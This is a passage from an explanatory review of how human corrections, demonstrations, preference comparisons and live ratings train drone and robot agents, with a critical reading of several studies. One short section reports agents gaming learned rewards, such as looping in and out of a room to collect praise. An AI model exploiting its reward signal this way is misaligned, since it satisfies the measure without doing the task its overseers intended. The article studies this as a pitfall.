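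The figure for drones without help is less reliable. Islam prints the same average and standard deviation for them in the simple scenario, even though the thesis also says they reach about 90% there. One of the two entries is probably a copying error. The comparison between corrections and demonstrations doesn't depend on this figure.

Human demonstrations had a much weaker effect. Compared with training without help, they significantly improved the learning curve (p = 0.036) but not the final success rate (p = 0.67). They did no better on either measure than the same number of episodes from a trained agent. A team that already has a competent agent can generate thousands of such episodes without asking anyone to play.

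### How much of the gain came from people

The agent that people corrected was probably about as good as the one that supplied the machine-made episodes, which had learned to win about 85% of its games. A corrected episode can therefore include long stretches of competent flying by the agent, with human input at the moments that looked wrong. This makes the comparison with demonstrations one between a student working with a good agent and a student working alone.

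The comparison in the second row of the table is fairer because both sets of recordings came from trained agents and contained only wins, but people had intervened in one of them. Training on the corrected set led to a final success rate of 95.3%, compared with 86.2% for the uncorrected set, a significant difference (p = 0.036). The volunteers' corrections evidently helped, even though the volunteers won only 64% of games on their own. People can improve an agent that plays better than they do by noticing when it is about to fail, which is easier than flying five drones well for a whole game.

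Islam and colleagues attribute the benefit to variety. The corrected episodes covered 4,116 more distinct positions than the trained agent's episodes and 2,761 more than the human demonstrations. Their entropy, which measures how evenly the flights spread over the map, was also higher, by more than 10% according to the paper and more than 20% according to the thesis. Variety would help with compounding error because, when a drone strays, the recordings are more likely to include an example of what to do next. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quality, and longer flights would also cover more positions.

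Hidden information may also be part of the explanation. As in FireCommander, a volunteer who sees the whole map may steer a drone using information the drone can't observe, such as where its teammates are. In a corrected episode, the agent chose many of the moves using only what each drone could observe, so those moves are easier for another agent to imitate.

The volunteers corrected one agent's mistakes, and their recordings were then used to train a new agent. Hester and colleagues describe an older method, DAGGER, that repeatedly queries the expert during training about situations outside the expert's own recordings, so the expert has to stay available throughout. The airport volunteers could leave once they had finished their episodes, but their recordings don't cover the crude mistakes a new agent makes early in training. The corrections become more relevant as the new agent improves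 enough to make the same mistakes as the old one.

The total should include the episodes used to train the first agent. If it needed 3,500 episodes to become worth correcting, and the new agent needed another 1,000 to reach 80%, the total is 4,500. That is more than the lower estimate for learning without help and only slightly less than the higher one, so the saving in episodes largely disappears and the remaining benefit is the higher final success rate. Extra episodes cost little in a simulator but would be expensive with real aircraft, and Islam and colleagues give the cost and risk of practice as a reason to use human help. Continuing to train the corrected agent, instead of starting again, might keep more of the saving.

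The five runs show how much results vary by chance between training runs, but they all used corrections from the same 11 people. They don't show whether another 11 would have produced equally useful recordings, or whether the volunteers contradicted one another, in which case the margin loss would have trained the network toward conflicting actions. Experienced drone operators would probably win more than 64% of their demonstration games, which could narrow the gap, but they might also make better corrections.

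### Workload

After each round, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, answering each question on a slider from 1 to 21. They rated corrections lower than demonstrations for mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and they rated their own performance as better with corrections. Physical demand did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising because the task needs only a mouse.

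The clearest difference was in mental demand, which was higher for demonstrations than for corrections. When each of the 11 demonstration scores is paired with each of the 11 correction scores, the test result corresponds to demonstrating being more demanding in 113 of the 121 pairs.

However, all the participants gave demonstrations first and corrections second. By the correction round, they had practised the controls and watched the intruder attack dozens of times, so almost any version of the task would have felt easier. Having half the group start with corrections would have controlled for this.

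Another problem is that Islam and colleagues changed the standard questionnaire to ask how demanding the task was compared with the previous round. A low score after the correction round therefore means that correcting was easier than demonstrating, not necessarily that it was easy. After the demonstration round, there was no earlier round to compare with, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much the workload fell.

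The direction of the result is still believable, since watching five competent drones should be easier than steering five that can do nothing on their own. But a poorly trained agent might need correcting every few seconds, which could be as tiring as demonstrating, or more so. The first agent's training therefore accounts for some of the volunteers' comfort as well as some of the quality of their recordings. Sessions of 30 to 40 minutes also show little about the strain of a long shift in which the agent rarely fails but someone must keep watching.

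### Too little advice and too much

A second experiment on the airport problem, published in 2025, varied how much advice the drones received. Its design has three layers, from top to bottom: a human supervisor who can override the other two, a fixed rule that assigns each defender to the closest intruder, and a learned policy that steers each defender toward its target.

The bottom layer learns by an *actor-critic* method. One network, the actor, is the policy. Another, the critic, estimates how good the actor's choices are. When an adviser supplies an action, the actor learns to copy it, and the rest of the time it learns from the critic's estimates. If advice arrives at random for a share $p$ of the training, the actor is in effect minimising

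$$L = p\,L_{\text{copy}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{self}}$$

The drone learns entirely by itself at $p = 0$ and only imitates at $p = 1$. The researchers trained the agent for 1,000 games, repeated the training ten times, and tested it on new arrangements of drones.

The agent learned faster and won more often with advice 10% of the time than with none. Raising the share to 20% improved its success rate further and made the ten runs more alike. At 100%, the agent performed poorly in the tests because it had never had a chance to explore on its own. The researchers reported no results for shares between 20% and 100%, so it is unclear at what point more advice starts to hurt performance. The drones also received advice about rewards as well as actions, so it is hard to tell how much the copied actions contributed.

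All the training advice came from a hand-written algorithm and an agent that had already been trained. The researchers left human advisers for later work. A program can answer as often as the experiment requires. If a game lasts 300 steps, advice on 20% of them over 1,000 games means 60,000 answers for a single drone, far more than anyone could ask of an air-defence specialist. A program also gives the same answer every time, which probably helped make the runs more consistent, though ten runs that had all copied the same mistake would look just as consistent.

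These results are consistent with the earlier finding that the share of recordings made no significant difference between 30% and 70%. That share measured how often the program drew on stored episodes. The drones still learned from reward on every step, including the recorded ones, and at least 30% of the steps came from their own flights. In the 2025 experiment, by contrast, 100% advice replaced learning from reward altogether. The Atari agents that only copied had failed in a similar way. Together, the results suggest that a large amount of human data does little harm as long as the agent keeps practising and learning from the consequences.

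After training, a human operator took part in a test where three intruders attacked five defenders. Two of the intruders were decoys that flew closer to the restricted zone and looked more urgent, while the third was the real threat. On its own, the trained agent chased the decoys. The fixed rule about chasing the closest intruder may be part of the reason, and advice to the bottom layer could not have changed that rule. When the operator helped direct the drones, the team stopped the attack. But the operator's help did not become training data, so the agent would chase the same decoys again.

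## Earthquake search: learning what an operator prefers

Everyone at the airport wanted to stop the intruder, and a reward of +1 for doing so captured that goal well enough. A search after an earthquake has no score that everyone accepts. One operator may want the drones to sweep the whole site before dark, while another wants them to fly slowly and look behind every wall. A third may care most about not losing a drone. To work for all of them, the software has to learn what its current operator prefers.

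### From choices to a reward model

The usual method is preference feedback, in which the operator chooses between two short recordings. Two research groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from such comparisons in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network, and many later methods build on that work.

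Suppose an operator watches clips of two search flights, A and B. The reward model is a second neural network. It takes each observation $o$ and action $a$ in a clip and outputs a predicted reward $\hat r(o,a)$. Adding up these rewards gives a total for each clip, $R_A$ and $R_B$. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which statisticians have used since 1952, turns the totals into a probability that the operator chooses A:

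$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

If A's total is 3 and B's is 2, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that the operator chooses A 73% of the time. Totals of 103 and 102 give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. The prediction is 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

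The reward model starts with random weights, so its first predictions are worthless. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the loss

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,B)} \big[\mu_A \log \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log \hat P(B \succ A)\big]$$

If the operator chose A, $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0, and for a tie both are 0.5. When the model predicts A with 73% probability, a choice of A adds 0.31 to the loss and a choice of B adds 1.31, so surprising answers change the weights more. If operators choose A in 90 of 100 such comparisons, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.2, where the model predicts A with 90% probability.

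People sometimes pick the wrong clip even when the better one is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, which limits the effect of any one mistake.

As the agent practises, it receives $\hat r$ from the reward model at every step and changes its policy to collect more of it. At the same time, the program picks pairs of clips from the latest practice, a person compares them, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far. The agent can keep practising while the person is busy.

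The operator has to keep making comparisons as the agent improves. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training in one test, their agent for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Similarly, a search drone whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of early crashes might learn to hover safely instead of searching for survivors.

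The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people needed three to five seconds per comparison. Most were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. With 700 comparisons, less than an hour of work, simulated robots learned to move nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, or about five hours, with mixed results. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function, by making 900 comparisons themselves.

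### More precise questions and fewer human answers

Asking operators to choose between two flights can hide disagreement among them. Suppose flight A is faster, flight B is safer, and half of the operators choose each. The reward model's loss is lowest when it assigns both flights the same reward, although no operator may think they are equally good. If 73% choose A, the loss is lowest when A's reward is 1 higher than B's. This gap is the same whether each operator chooses A 73% of the time or 73% of operators always want speed and the rest always want safety.

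*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this ambiguity by letting people name the qualities they are judging, such as speed or carefulness, and choose a winner on each. The reward model takes the quality's name as an extra input and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each quality separately. The policy receives a target score for each quality, so a user can change the balance later without retraining it. On six robot-arm tasks, such as folding shorts and setting a table, the method did 38 percentage points better than methods that used a sparse reward or a single overall choice.

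Preference feedback has also trained drones to fly stunts. The policies in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) learned in simulation and then flew a real 220-gram quadrotor. They reached 88.4% of the performance of a policy trained on a hand-made reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference method. Human choices agreed with the hand-made reward only 60.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers conclude that a hand-made reward may be a poor description of what people want from a stunt. Inconsistent answers would also lower the agreement, and they recommend studies with several judges to measure how consistent people are.

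When people give feedback on a team of robots, it is again hard to tell which robot earned the praise. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (2025) addresses this for a fleet of uncrewed boats by collecting feedback on individual boats, which is also easier to give.

Other researchers have automated most of the comparisons. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a model that interprets images and text judges the behaviour of a simulated robot arm. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot and generated the comparisons automatically. For example, a successful demonstration ranks above a failed attempt at the same task, and a video played forwards ranks above the same video with a section reversed. Robots that learned with this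 reward model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best alternative. These rules work because everyone agrees that a finished task is better than a failed one, but they can't determine whether an operator prefers a fast search or a careful one.

### Five drones and three types of operator

Huang, Luo and Liu (2021) studied this question with a team of five simulated drones in *Meta Preference Learning for Fast User Adaptation in Human-Supervisory Multi-Robot Deployments*. The drones search a 400-by-400-metre earthquake site for victims, fire and smoke. The operator judges them on progress (how quickly they finish), quality (how closely they look) and safety (how far they stay from obstacles).

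Huang and colleagues identified three types of operator in a preliminary study with about 20 volunteers. An "aggressive" operator puts progress far ahead of quality, and quality ahead of safety. A "reserved" operator ranks them in the opposite order, and a "medium" operator weighs all three equally. Nothing in the description of the volunteers suggests that they were rescue workers.

Four settings control how the team flies:

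| Setting | Range | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance between drones | 2–5 m | Progress, since a wider team covers more ground |
| Average speed | 3–8 m/s | Progress |
| Average height | 0–30 m | Quality, since higher drones are less likely to spot a target |
| Minimum distance from obstacles | 0–3 m | Safety |

The preferred settings depend on the situation. For each type of operator, the volunteers gave a range in four situations: in open ground, near an obstacle, near a target, and near both. A neural network learns to predict the four preferred settings from the drones' positions, speeds and accelerations and the locations of obstacles and targets. A conventional flight controller then steers the drones towards their goal while keeping to those settings.

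Unlike a reward model, this network predicts the settings directly, so no reinforcement learning follows. The drones can therefore change their behaviour within seconds, without thousands of training flights. However, the method can only capture preferences that correspond to one of the four settings, so an operator cannot ask for the school to be searched before the car park.

### How an instruction changes the settings

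The operator doesn't compare recordings. For each setting, they ask for more, less or no change. Huang and colleagues represent the instruction as

$$\text{Ins} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } h - R > 0.1 \\ 0 & \text{if } |h - R| \le 0.1 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the value that the operator wants and $R$ is the current value. The program adds a tenth of the instruction to the network's prediction, $\hat H$:

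$$\hat H_{\text{new}} = \hat H + 0.1 \times \text{Ins}$$

Suppose a scale from 0 to 1 represents speeds from 3 to 8 metres per second. The drones fly at 0.3, or 4.5 metres per second, and the operator wants 0.8, or 7 metres per second. The first request for more speed raises the value to 0.4. Three more raise it to 0.7, or 6.5 metres per second, which is close enough that the operator stops asking.

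Each new value becomes a training target for the network, which minimises half the squared distance between its predictions and those values. Because the network also receives the positions of obstacles and search targets, it can learn that this operator wants high speed in the open and lower speed near a collapsed building. The operator then doesn't need to adjust the setting at every building, as they would with a dial.

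### Learning how to adapt to a new person

A network that starts from random weights needs many instructions before its predictions are useful. Training it on everyone's preferences at once gives it a better start, but the result is a compromise between them. *Meta-learning* instead searches for starting weights that a few instructions can adapt to each person, even if those weights suit no one well at first.

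The first version that Huang and colleagues used is called MAML. It takes a batch of ten people and divides each person's preferences into two sets, one for adapting and one for checking. For each person $p$, it starts from the shared weights $\theta$ and takes a training step on the first set:

$$\theta'_p = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_p^{\text{adapt}}(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the error, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. MAML then measures how well the adapted weights predict the preferences in the second set, and changes the *starting* weights to reduce the total error:

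$$\min_\theta \sum_p L_p^{\text{check}}(\theta'_p)$$

The second version, Reptile, is simpler. It adapts the weights to each person in the batch, then moves the starting weights partway towards the average of the adapted weights.

A small example shows why this can save instructions. Suppose a network has one adjustable number, $c$, for caution, which starts at 0. The network predicts a speed of $5.5 - 1.5c$ metres per second and an obstacle distance of $1.5 + c$ metres. The operator asks for less speed, and training raises $c$ to 0.5. The speed falls from 5.5 to 4.75 metres per second, but the distance also rises from 1.5 to 2 metres, even though the operator never mentioned it. If cautious people in the training data usually wanted both lower speed and more distance, the operator doesn't have to ask for the extra distance separately.

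Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used MAML for reward models that learn from choices between clips. After training on ten earlier tasks, their method generally needed 20 times fewer comparisons to teach a simulated robot arm a new one. Earlier work had used up to 50,000 comparisons for some of these tasks, so a 20-fold cut can still leave 2,500, far too many to ask of one person. Hejna and Sadigh consider about a hundred manageable, and they also tried the method with real people on four simulated tasks. These people found many of the pairs impossible to tell apart, because the program had picked those on which its own estimates disagreed. Hejna and Sadigh added a button to skip such pairs. (Other work also weighs the value of an answer against the interruption, as Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh did in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*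 (2023).)

### Results of the earthquake study

Twenty volunteers could not supply enough data for meta-learning, so Huang and colleagues simulated the rest. They drew settings at random from the ranges the volunteers had given for each type, which produced about 20,000 samples, a third from each type. Each sample represented one imaginary person's operating style. They kept another 30 samples, suggested by volunteers, for testing.

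After two updates, both versions of meta-learning had a test error below 0.05, while the networks without it were still above that level. If all settings are on a scale from 0 to 1 and the four errors are equal, an error of 0.05 means each setting is off by about 0.16, which is 0.8 metres per second in speed or almost 5 metres in height. The drones would fly roughly as the operator wanted, though a careful operator might well ask for another adjustment.

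Huang and colleagues also measured how long each intervention lasted, counted as the number of steps for which the drones needed instructions before they flew acceptably. The average was 12.6 steps with meta-learning and 21.9 without it, a reduction of 42.4%. The spread shrank even more, from 17 steps without meta-learning to 3.7 with it. Some interventions without meta-learning were therefore probably very long, and avoiding those may matter more to a busy operator than the lower average. The drones also needed fewer separate interventions for all three types.

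These counts measure workload only indirectly. Huang and colleagues argue that fewer and shorter interventions mean less mental effort, but they report no questionnaire like the one the airport volunteers filled in. Their formula for instructions also describes an unusually reliable operator, who notices every difference greater than 0.1 and always asks for the right change. A person watching five drones may miss a small difference in height, or ask for less speed when the problem is that a drone is too close to a wall.

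### People outside the three types

The test samples came from the same preliminary study as the training data, so the results show fast adaptation to people who resemble the three types. Their preferences are easy to learn, probably because one round of instructions is enough in principle to identify their type, and the network already has the typical settings for each type. Identifying one of three equally common types takes 1.6 bits of information, while one round, with three options for each of four settings, can carry up to 6.3 bits.

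An operator whose preferences fit no type would have to specify 16 values, one for each of four settings in each of four situations. Choosing all 16 from ten levels each takes about 53 bits. This would take at least nine rounds, even if every instruction carried as much information as possible.

Meta-learning could make such an operator's work harder. An experienced searcher might want the drones to fly slowly but close to the walls, to look through broken windows. In the model with a single number for caution, asking for less speed would also move the drones away from the walls, and the operator would have to correct that. Hejna and Sadigh expect their own method to have a similar limit. They write that if a new task is very different from the earlier ones, training a reward model from scratch should work better than adapting one.

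More varied simulated people might help. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used meta-learning to adapt a language model's answers to individual users, training it on more than a million simulated preferences. They found that the simulated users had to differ widely from one another while each remained consistent, and they created 1,500 of them for general questions. The personalised answers won 87% of comparisons in tests with simulated users and about 70% with 50 real people. The method therefore transferred to real people, but the simulated tests overstated how well it worked.

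### Simulated answers compared with human ones

Simulated preferences are common in this field because they are free and instant. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of preference learning and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on anyone other than the researchers.

The simulated answers usually come from a program that knows the true reward and always picks the clip with the higher total. On most of the simulated robot tasks in the 2017 experiments, a human answer was from half as useful to just as useful as one from such a program. Human answers were more useful than the program's on the Ant robot task, apparently because Christiano and colleagues had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

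Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared human and programmed answers more thoroughly in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* A simulated two-legged figure learned to stand, walk and run from 1,000 comparisons per task. The answers came either from a program or from a majority vote of 50 people on each pair. After the first round, when the figure was still moving almost at random, policies trained on human answers did better. Results were then nearly identical until the last round of answers. After that round, policies trained on human answers reached 61% of the best available score for standing, compared with 96% for those trained on the program's answers. The gaps were smaller for walking (80% compared with 91%) and running (53% compared with 60%).

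Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target, because the clips look so alike. The scoring also favoured the program, since the same reward function produced both its answers and the final scores. The finding suggests that real operators of the earthquake drones could quickly correct a team that flies far too fast, but would make the final small adjustments less reliably than simulated operators.

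### Preferred searches and successful searches

Huang and colleagues measured how closely the drones followed an operator's wishes. They did not compare how many victims the drones found using the aggressive, medium and reserved styles, so their results can't show which style is best. An operator may prefer speed because it saves lives, or because a slow search is frustrating to watch.

Which operator is right depends on the site. Suppose drones flying at 4 metres per second spot 85% of the victims in one pass, and drones flying at 8 metres per second spot 70% but can cover the site twice in the same time. If every victim has the same chance of being seen on each pass, two fast passes find 91% of them, and the aggressive operator is right. But if the first fast pass misses victims because they are under concrete slabs, the second misses them too, so the total stays at 70% and the reserved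 operator is right.

Researchers could measure this in the same simulator by placing victims in the rubble and counting how many the agent finds with each style. Operators who saw those counts before giving instructions might ask for different settings.

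## Search tasks with live ratings, and who decides when feedback is given

The operators in the earthquake study gave an instruction only when they wanted a change. A person can instead rate the agent continuously while it moves. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), from Duke University and the Army Research Laboratory, presents a method for this. The paper mentions search and rescue, disaster response and medical emergencies as settings where time is short, but its tests used three video games. The 50 adults who rated the agents had no training in the tasks and were not recruited as emergency responders.

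### The games and the reward

Two of the games are searches. In Find Treasure, the agent has to reach a treasure in a maze that stays dark until the agent has explored it. In hide-and-seek, it has to catch a computer-controlled hider that moves away when the seeker comes near. Each attempt lasts at most 15 seconds. The agent works from an overhead picture of the area it has uncovered and chooses the next point to head for. The third game, bowling, is much simpler.

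The rater watches the game and moves a mouse over a scale that runs from bad to good, without clicking. Earlier systems usually offered only buttons for good, neutral and bad. The mouse position gives a number between −1 and 1, and the program adds it to the game's own reward at every step:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{game}}$$

In the search games, the agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 10 for reaching the target. Suppose it comes to a junction where one corridor is unexplored and the other leads back to the start. The game score for a step into either corridor is −1. If the rater gives 0.6 for the unexplored corridor and −0.5 for the other, the totals are −0.4 and −1.5, so the agent has a reason to prefer the unexplored corridor before it has ever found the target.

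MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) warn in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that treating praise as reward often produces *positive reward cycles*. An agent that is praised for entering a room, and not criticized for leaving it, can collect reward by going in and out repeatedly. The step penalty in the search games happens to prevent this, because the highest rating only cancels the penalty and loitering can never earn more than zero. A rescue simulator with a smaller time penalty would not have this protection.

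Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with an improved version of an older method, Deep TAMER. Deep TAMER trains a network to predict the rating for each action, and the agent chooses the action with the highest predicted rating. This method ignores everything after the next rating and has no obvious way to use the game's own reward.

### Matching a late rating to the right moment

MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay between an event and its rating at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. To account for this delay, Deep TAMER spreads each rating over a window of recent actions. GUIDE moves every rating back by a fixed time, 1 second in the search games and 2 seconds in bowling. If a trainer in a search game moves the mouse to "bad" 7 seconds into an attempt, the low rating applies to what the agent was doing at 6 seconds.

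Zhang and colleagues chose these delays by trying the games themselves. If a rater reacts in half a second, the 1-second shift attaches each rating to a moment half a second too early, when the agent in a 15-second chase may have been in a different corridor.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) found that agents generally learned less when experts took control late than when they did so promptly. An expert who takes control just before a robot hits a tree teaches it to avoid trees, but not to stay on the path.

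### A stand-in for the rater

While the person rates, a second network learns to imitate them. It receives the situation $s$ and the agent's action $a$, predicts a rating $\hat H(s,a)$, and adjusts its weights to reduce the distance from the person's actual rating $f$:

$$\lVert f - \hat H(s,a) \rVert_2$$

The program keeps one in five recordings out of this training to check that the network has not just memorised the ratings. When the person leaves, the network supplies the ratings and the agent keeps practising. The network is a reward model like those trained on choices between clips, except that it learns from scores.

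The agent may soon play better than either the person or the network could. Boyuan Chen, who directs the Duke laboratory, defends the idea in Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024) by pointing out that many coaches of champions were never champions themselves. The comparison fits the person better than the network, because a human coach can raise the standard as the player improves, while the network keeps the standards it learned before the person left.

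### Results with 50 raters

The agents trained with a person for ten minutes in each search game and with the stand-in for another ten. All the methods did about equally well in bowling. In the search games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same reinforcement learning algorithm without ratings, and up to 50% higher than Deep TAMER's. These figures are probably percentage points, since Zhang and colleagues plot success rates as curves and describe a similar gap in points. The largest gaps seem to come from the 15 raters with the best scores on a set of cognitive tests. Averaged over all 50 raters, GUIDE led Deep TAMER by up to 40 points. GUIDE also reached the unrated agents' level in half the training time.

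Part of the benefit probably came from better exploration. After two minutes of feedback from the top 15 raters, agents uncovered the maze faster than unrated agents. The difference disappeared later in training, as the unrated agents also learned to explore.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a hand-written reward function that gave the agent credit for exploring until the target came into view, and then for getting closer to it. They treat this as an upper limit on what human ratings could achieve, and agents trained by the top 15 raters came close to it. So for these games, a programmer who knew the task could do at least as well as a live rater. Live ratings should be most useful where nobody can write such a reward function, but these games do not test that case.

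### Which people trained better agents

Before the games, each person took six short tests. They lined up a ball with a target by eye, clicked when a screen changed colour, predicted where a moving ball would go, rotated shapes mentally, fitted shapes together and recognised a maze from a video. People with higher overall scores trained better agents (p = 0.001). Mental rotation and shape fitting were the strongest predictors. People with faster reflexes got better results in hide-and-seek, probably because they gave their ratings closer to the right moment.

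The overall result is stronger evidence than the links between single tests and single games, because six tests and three games make 18 pairs, and about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. *CREW* (2024), the same laboratory's paper on the software platform that GUIDE uses, had also reported that high scorers trained better Deep TAMER agents, most clearly in Find Treasure, but it drew no general conclusion from these early results.

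None of the tests measured knowledge of how to search, so they can't show whether an experienced searcher who is poor at mental rotation would train a better agent than a student who is good at it. The platform can scale the hide-and-seek map up to a search-and-rescue scene, which would be better suited to testing this.

### The same action can earn praise or blame

GUIDE's stand-in is based on the assumption that the same action in the same situation always deserves the same rating. MacGlashan and colleagues had already shown that people do not rate this way. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk quickly to a goal without crossing certain squares. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50.

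In the last round, every dog took the same safe but indirect route. The dogs differed only in how they had behaved in the two earlier rounds. Workers whose dog had behaved badly gave the first step of the route an average of +9.8. Those whose dog had already taken that route gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had behaved well gave it −10.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such ratings resemble the *advantage* of an action, which measures how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour:

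$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking the action, and $V(s)$ is the expected return if the agent behaves as it usually does. If an action is worth 0.5 and the agent usually achieves 0.3, the person rates the action +0.2. Once the agent usually achieves 0.7, the person rates the same action −0.2. A model trained on both ratings to stand in for the person would predict something near zero, although both ratings made sense when the person gave them.

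Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, found the same inconsistency in the ratings from GUIDE's 50 participants. Nearly identical stretches of play received very different ratings at different times. Ji and Chen suggest that people first reward an agent for trying things and later expect it to head for the goal, though tiredness and lapses of attention may also contribute.

The program compares ratings only with others from about the same time. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and turns them into 45 pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. A reward model then learns from the pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula. Ten minutes of rating produces about 1,200 scores, so the model gets plenty of comparisons without asking the person for more.

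For the 15 raters with the best test scores, the new reward models trained better agents than GUIDE's original stand-in in all three games. When Ji and Chen included all 50 raters, the results in Find Treasure fell slightly below GUIDE's. They then averaged the votes of all 50 raters' reward models on every pair and trained a new model on the averages. This model did best in every game and outperformed the hand-written reward in both searches. It did about equally well whether they used it to continue training the top 15 raters' agents or all 50 raters' agents.

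Voting doesn't remove mistakes that the raters share. If all 50 people reward movement and none rewards a second look into a dark corner, the combined model will also undervalue the second look.

### Feedback from people who are doing something else

GUIDE's raters only had to watch and rate, whereas Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied people who had another job to do at the same time. At the German Aerospace Center (DLR), participants wore virtual-reality headsets and sorted crates by the colour of the objects inside them. The setting was an industrial workshop, where a humanoid robot brought the crates and took them away, crossing paths with two other robots.

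Participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to rate whether the robot kept enough distance from others. For one group of 21, a rating window opened after every three crates the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 could open the same window whenever they wanted. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes. All 44 participants worked at the institute's two sites or were otherwise recruited there, and their average age was 33.

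| | Prompted | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Share of positive answers | 93% | 78% |

Prompting produced more answers, with no credible difference in workload or in the time each answer took. But the experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate difference in workload. Coroiu and colleagues also excluded four participants who gave no feedback. If all four were in the unprompted group, including them would lower that group's average to about 4.5 answers.

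The unprompted answers were much more closely related than the prompted ones to how safe people felt, as measured by a questionnaire afterwards. In the statistical model, a one-unit increase on the normalised safety scale multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9 in the unprompted group and 1.07 in the prompted group. Starting from the group averages, an unprompted person who felt one unit safer than average would give a thumbs-up about 91% of the time, and one who felt one unit less safe about 55% of the time. In the prompted group, both would do so about 93% of the time, so the prompted answers were almost no help in identifying who felt unsafe.

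The size of this difference is uncertain. The model's coefficient for it is 1.0, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.9. People answered the questionnaire after the session, so pressing thumbs-down several times may have made them report feeling less safe.

The evidence on physical danger is weaker. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that unprompted answers were also more sensitive to close encounters with the robot, but the interval for that effect includes zero. Their coefficients point slightly the other way, since a greater threat of collision went with fewer thumbs-ups in the prompted group and made almost no difference in the unprompted group.

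### Why the prompts drew positive answers

The prompt appeared just after the robot had done something useful by completing a delivery. People may have judged only the last few seconds, even if a worrying encounter had happened a minute earlier. The wording also encouraged approval, because the robots stopped automatically if they came within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always technically sufficient even if it felt too small. Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their results show that this prompt worked badly, but one shown straight after a close pass, asking whether the robot had felt too near, might do much better.

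A thumbs-up given almost automatically carries little information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 0.37 bits if it is positive 93% of the time, as the prompted answers were, and at most 0.76 bits if it is positive 78% of the time, as the unprompted ones were. An average of nine prompted answers per person could therefore carry about 3.4 bits in total, and an average of five unprompted answers about 4.0. The unprompted group answered less often but made more complaints per person, roughly 1.2 compared with 0.6.

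The timing of feedback is itself informative. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots and tended to take over when progress had stalled. Their actions were better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so the timing of a takeover may be a more reliable signal than the action that follows. But people do not have a fixed threshold for intervening. Earlier research described in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seemed more competent.

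The DLR experiment measured the quality of the answers, but nobody trained the robot on them. Conventional navigation software steered the robot throughout. It is still unknown whether five unprompted answers would improve a robot more than nine prompted ones.

### Twenty studies and one emergency

Coroiu and colleagues also reviewed research on robots that learn from human feedback. They searched one database for records from 2020 to 2025, found 199, and kept 20. To qualify, a study had to involve real participants and measure effects on both the people and the robot. They list ten studies with fewer than 25 participants and five larger ones, and note that even the larger groups did not represent the intended users.

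Only one of the 20 studies in the review, the earthquake study by Huang and colleagues, concerned emergencies or disasters. The selection rules leave out other relevant work, including GUIDE, so the true number is higher. Still, the review shows how little researchers have measured people's experience. Five studies assessed mental workload, but only one measured trust and one measured perceived safety.

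### When a responder's hands are busy

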